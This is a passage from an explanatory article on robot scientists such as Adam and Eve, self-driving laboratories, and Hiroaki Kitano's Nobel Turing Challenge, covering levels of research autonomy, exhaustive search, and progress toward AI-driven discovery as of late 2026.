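According to Williams and colleagues, people contributed intellectually only by engineering the assays and defining the regression problem. People also prepared the yeast, maintained the machine and, because the team had not fully connected the steps, started some of the programs by hand. A new assay took about one person-month and cost around $15,000.

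People contributed more than this account suggests. The strains in a well differed mainly in their DHFR, so any compound that slowed only the parasite strains probably acted on that enzyme. People had therefore built the explanation for a hit into the assay. Eve's own hypotheses predicted how active a compound would be, but not why. In this respect Eve did less than Adam, whose hypotheses were about what a gene does. People also did the work that turned the two hits into findings, including the tests on purified enzymes and, for triclosan, the experiments on live parasites.

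### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs a closed loop, usually to find the best material, molecule or reaction conditions. King calls Eve the "primary conceptual ancestor" of these laboratories and gives Adam the same role for AI systems that reason from hypotheses.

King led Eve's development, so this judgment is not neutral, but others partly agree. The review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* credits Adam and Eve together with setting the template that later laboratories elaborated, but describes programmable chemistry as a parallel development. Eve was clearly an early example of an automated laboratory. Its influence on later ones is harder to establish, since a similar design does not prove influence.

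Such laboratories are now common. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026) counts 50 at the University of Toronto alone. People still need to check their results. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, recounts how the team at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported in 2023 that the lab had made dozens of new materials autonomously. The journal *Nature* later corrected the paper, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

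More recently, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an AI agent that chose and ran measurements on a chemical analysis instrument to compare oxidants, one of the ingredients needed to make an organic dye. People set the limits of the campaign, and within them the agent submitted the measurements, interpreted the data, flagged failed experiments and ranked the oxidants. Its ranking matched the one from a conventional analysis program, and chemists confirmed its reading of the data. As with Eve, the evidence that it chose measurements efficiently comes from replaying stored results. In the replay, the agent reached the highest-yielding conditions at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

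## What Kitano proposed and what he said would be new

Hiroaki Kitano is a founder of RoboCup, a grand challenge that began in 1997 and aims to build a team of humanoid robots that can beat the human World Cup champions at soccer by 2050. In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, Kitano (2016) proposed a similar challenge for science. He called for an AI system that could make biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, but set no deadline.

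Kitano based his case on the limits of human scientists. They publish over a million papers a year, far more than anyone can read, and the papers leave out details. One of his examples is a sentence about a protein that exports a pair of joined proteins from the cell nucleus. The sentence omits where the pair goes and whether every form of the exporting protein can do this. Readers fill in such details from their own knowledge, and may fill them in differently. They must also decide what to do with findings that contradict the majority, since some are errors and others may point to a major discovery.

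According to King, the challenge began as an organized effort at a workshop in London in February 2020. In his 2021 paper, Kitano thanks King and the AI researcher Yolanda Gil for helping to start it, so King later judged the progress of an effort he had helped organize. The paper appeared in *npj Systems Biology and Applications*. Kitano is the journal's editor-in-chief, but he took no part in the review or the decision to publish.

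The 2021 paper set a target date of 2050, dropped the restriction to biomedicine and divided the task into two goals. The first is to build an AI Scientist that does research with a high degree of autonomy and makes discoveries at scale. The second is to build one that chooses strategically what to study and can explain its methods, its reasoning and the value of its findings, in publications and elsewhere. Kitano thought a machine that met both goals would be almost comparable to a top human scientist.

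### The Feigenbaum test and the prize

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2003, Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's makers, proposed a version in which the judge is an expert in a scientific field and questions a human expert and a machine as colleagues. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart.

Kitano imagines this happening outside any formal test. A developer could give an AI Scientist an invented name and a researcher ID and let it publish. People took the work of Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, seriously without knowing who Nakamoto was. Kitano would consider the challenge practically achieved once the Nobel committee had to worry about whether a possible winner was a human or an AI. An undated presentation on the National Academies website goes further, describing a committee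 that gives the prize to an AI system without noticing that it is one.

Kitano uses the prize only as a symbol for the level of discovery he has in mind, and he chose it partly to stir controversy. It would also be an awkward test because only living people and organizations are eligible, according to *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, a 2025 Scientific American article reprinted from *Nature*. The 2024 prizes involving AI honored people for building it. The physics prize went to pioneers of neural networks, and half of the chemistry prize went to people behind AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structures of proteins.

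Kitano left open whether an AI Scientist would pass the Feigenbaum test. It might work so differently from people that an expert would recognize it at once. It could then fail the test and still do better science.

### Open-ended discovery instead of rediscovery

Kitano says the challenge is distinctive because the system must search an open-ended domain for important discoveries, rather than rediscover known results or imitate supposed human thought processes. The contrast is fair for BACON, which did both, but weaker for Adam, whose findings were new, and for AM and EURISKO, which had no fixed target. However, none of these systems combined open-ended exploration with laboratory experiments.

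Kitano's own plan has a narrower first stage, which should deal only with hypotheses that link a biological process to a molecular mechanism, because he argues that all biological phenomena result from interactions between molecules. Where one mechanism depends on others, the system would generate hypotheses about those too and test them first. This hypothesis space is far larger than Adam's, which linked single genes to single enzymes, but people would still have chosen the form of the hypotheses.

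Later stages would have to go beyond that form. Some processes, such as a sudden switch of a whole network of molecules from one state to another, can be understood only at the level of the network, and explaining them requires mathematical concepts as well as facts about molecules. Kitano lists techniques that might help a machine generate hypotheses of this kind, but he does not have a worked-out method. Adam lacked one too, so it could not suggest that a gene regulates other enzymes.

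### Autonomy instead of automation

Kitano describes Adam and Eve as highly automated but "not autonomous", because people had designed both the problem and the process in detail. King calls Adam's discovery loop "fully autonomous". King's scale of autonomy helps explain the disagreement.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carries out the calculations or searches requested | All the scientific work |
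| 1 | Performs one task, such as analyzing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2 | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Select, approve and carry information between steps |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments in a closed loop | Set the question and the possible experiments |
| 4 | Runs a research program, including its own subsidiary questions | Set broad goals, resources and limits |
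| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing within the discovery process |

Adam belongs at level 3. King calls it autonomous because it ran the loop by itself, while Kitano says it was not autonomous because people decided what the loop was for. They hardly disagree about what the robot did, and King also writes that people defined the kinds of experiment Adam and Eve could perform.

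Kitano expects a semi-autonomous stage, roughly King's level 4, in which people decide what to investigate and the machine works out how. People could ask it to find a way of turning one type of body cell into another, for example, but "cure cancer" would be too abstract for early systems. A machine that chose its own topics, as Kitano's second goal requires, would be close to level 5. Kitano is therefore asking for one or two levels more autonomy, on King's scale, than the robot scientists had.

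Kitano wanted human experts to command and monitor an AI Scientist because it could make discoveries that harm people or the planet. He thought greater autonomy might require strict ethical rules and enforcement, and that such systems would ultimately affect national security. He also doubted complete autonomy was possible, since the owner's intentions would influence even a system left to run freely.

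### A continuous flow of discoveries

Kitano says an AI Scientist has to keep making discoveries, and at scale. Adam came closest with its 12 new findings, but these were all of one kind. To keep going, a machine would have to move on to new kinds of question without people rebuilding it, whereas Eve needed about a month of someone's work for each new assay.

Kitano expects the speed of the cycle of hypothesis and experiment to limit the whole enterprise. He is optimistic about automating it, citing an analysis of more than 1,600 papers which found that robots already on the market could carry out 86–89% of the experimental protocols. But if a project needs ten protocols, and each independently has an 87% chance of being suitable for a robot, robots could do all ten in only about a quarter of such projects.

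Software makes the imbalance worse, because producing hypotheses takes far fewer resources than running experiments. King warns that a million agents generating hypotheses could create a bottleneck in testing instead of speeding up science. He would measure progress by how much reliable knowledge a system produces for the time, money and materials it uses.

### A form of science unlike the human one

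Kitano wants to create an alternative form of science rather than copy the way people do it. His most concrete example is how a machine would handle papers that contradict each other. It would split its record of scientific knowledge into several internally consistent versions and keep estimating how probable each one is. New data might rule out a version, split it again, or allow two versions to merge by showing that each is correct under different conditions. Whenever an assumption changed, the system would re-evaluate every hypothesis that depended on it.

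The parts of this idea are old. Kitano points to truth maintenance systems, an established kind of AI software that tracks which conclusions depend on which assumptions. DENDRAL also worked in a way no chemist would, by listing every structure its rules allowed. Doing this for the whole scientific literature, including its errors and fabrications, would be new.

AI has since become more like humans, because language models learn mainly from what people have written. King points out that training a model to predict existing scientific text rewards it for conforming to that text. Such a model can pick up a field's fashions and blind spots along with its knowledge. King thinks developers will have to deliberately build in different ways of thinking, for example by combining models with different training data and methods of reasoning.

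### Exhaustive search

Kitano puts exhaustive search at the core of the AI Scientist. In 2016, he argued that scientists care so much about asking the right question because their time and money are limited. If a machine could quickly generate and test every logically possible hypothesis, he wrote, they would have much less need to choose well, and scientific intuition would become "obsolete". He noted that early AI researchers had wrongly believed that brute force could never master chess.

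The 2021 paper adds what Kitano calls the horizon problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory can pursue either a result worth 5, which leads to another worth 6, or a result worth 1, which leads to another worth 100. Nobody can foresee the result worth 100 until someone has obtained the one worth 1. If the laboratory always takes the most promising next step, it will never reach the result worth 100. A machine that also tests seemingly worthless hypotheses would find it.

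One of Kitano's case studies illustrates this argument. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too much of a chemical by mistake, and a thin film formed. Shirakawa's follow-up work led to plastics that conduct electricity and to a Nobel Prize. No sensible plan would have included that experiment, but Kitano expects AI Scientists to try such experiments on purpose, for instance with concentrations a thousand times higher or lower than usual.

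His main analogy comes from the board game Go. The program AlphaGo began by learning from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves, learned only by playing against itself, and became stronger than both AlphaGo and the best human players. Kitano takes this as evidence for unbiased exploration. It is good evidence that human examples can limit a program, but poor evidence for exhaustive search, because AlphaGo Zero saw only a minute fraction of Go's about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. It succeeded by learning which moves were worth examining.

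Kitano acknowledges that science is harder than Go because the hypothesis space may be infinite, scientific knowledge is often inaccurate, and experiments are slow and expensive. Even a well-defined question can require too many experiments. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which form about 18 million pairs and 36 billion sets of three. At Adam's rate of a thousand experiments a day, testing every pair once would take 49 years, and testing every set of three would take nearly 100,000 years.

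Experience with robot scientists also favors choosing experiments carefully. Doing so cut costs for King's 2004 prototype and, under most conditions, in the simulation of Eve. King describes a more recent program, BATCHIE, that chose which drug combinations to test in a study of 206 drugs and 16 cell lines. It made useful predictions after about 4% of the possible experiments.

These three cases don't refute the argument from the horizon problem, because in each one people had decided in advance what to look for, and the software found it with fewer resources. Kitano is concerned with results whose value nobody can recognize yet.

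Kitano responds to the problem of cost by saying that AI Scientists will have limited resources too, and that learning how to sample the hypothesis space will be one of the most important areas of research. He cites a robotic system that used a statistical method to decide what to try and found good conditions for growing retinal cells among 200 million combinations. His reply is reasonable, but it gives up literally exhaustive search. It leaves the more plausible idea that a machine should choose experiments for what they will reveal, not for how important people expect the results to be. The 2004 prototype already did this in a tiny hypothesis space. King proposes a compromise in which AI Scientists suppress low-value proposals but reserve some resources for speculative ones.

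### The challenge in late 2026

Sony CSL's undated notice *Interview with Hiroaki Kitano Featured in The Observer* repeats Kitano's goal of 2050. In October 2025, King told Scientific American that AI would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and that the question was whether this would take 10 years or 50. Sam Rodriques, who runs the San Francisco research laboratory FutureHouse, predicted a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. In AFP's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026), two winners of the 2026 medicine prize welcome AI as long as researchers use it as a tool and do not rely on it entirely.

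In August 2026, more than 23 years before the deadline, King called progress "ahead of schedule". He also wrote that no existing system had the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

Whole research projects are much harder for AI than their separate parts. Scientific American reports a study in which 57 AI agents completed individual research tasks about 70% of the time but entire projects only 1% of the time. Accumulated errors could explain much of the gap, since an agent that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 3% of the time. These agents are now more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

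Robin, a system of language-model agents from FutureHouse, searched the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed treating it by helping retinal cells clear away debris. It suggested drugs to test, analyzed the data and identified ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, as a candidate. People carried out the experiments on cells in the laboratory, not on patients.

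Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, classify Robin as fully autonomous and credit it with independently proposing a new use for an existing drug. King notes that Robin lacks a fully automated way to run experiments. On his scale it seems to fit level 2, one below Adam. Yet Robin can consider a far wider range of hypotheses than Adam could, which is why King wants evaluators to report autonomy and generality separately.

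The importance of a discovery is a separate matter from the system's level. As King points out, research at level 5 can still turn out to be trivial or mistaken, and a machine at level 3 could find something important.

King has set out what a system would have to do to meet the Nobel Turing Challenge:

- make a new and important discovery
- contribute the decisive idea itself
- work with a high and well-documented degree of autonomy
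- provide strong evidence that survives independent checks
- explain the result and its limitations
- succeed on more than one problem

Adam completed the full experimental loop and its findings were new, but they were too modest to meet this standard. Robin's proposed treatment would matter more if it worked in patients, but people had to run the experiments.

King accepts formal proof as well as experiment, so mathematical discoveries can count, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof without growing yeast or waiting days for a result, so mathematics avoids the slow and expensive testing that, in Kitano's view, makes science harder than Go.
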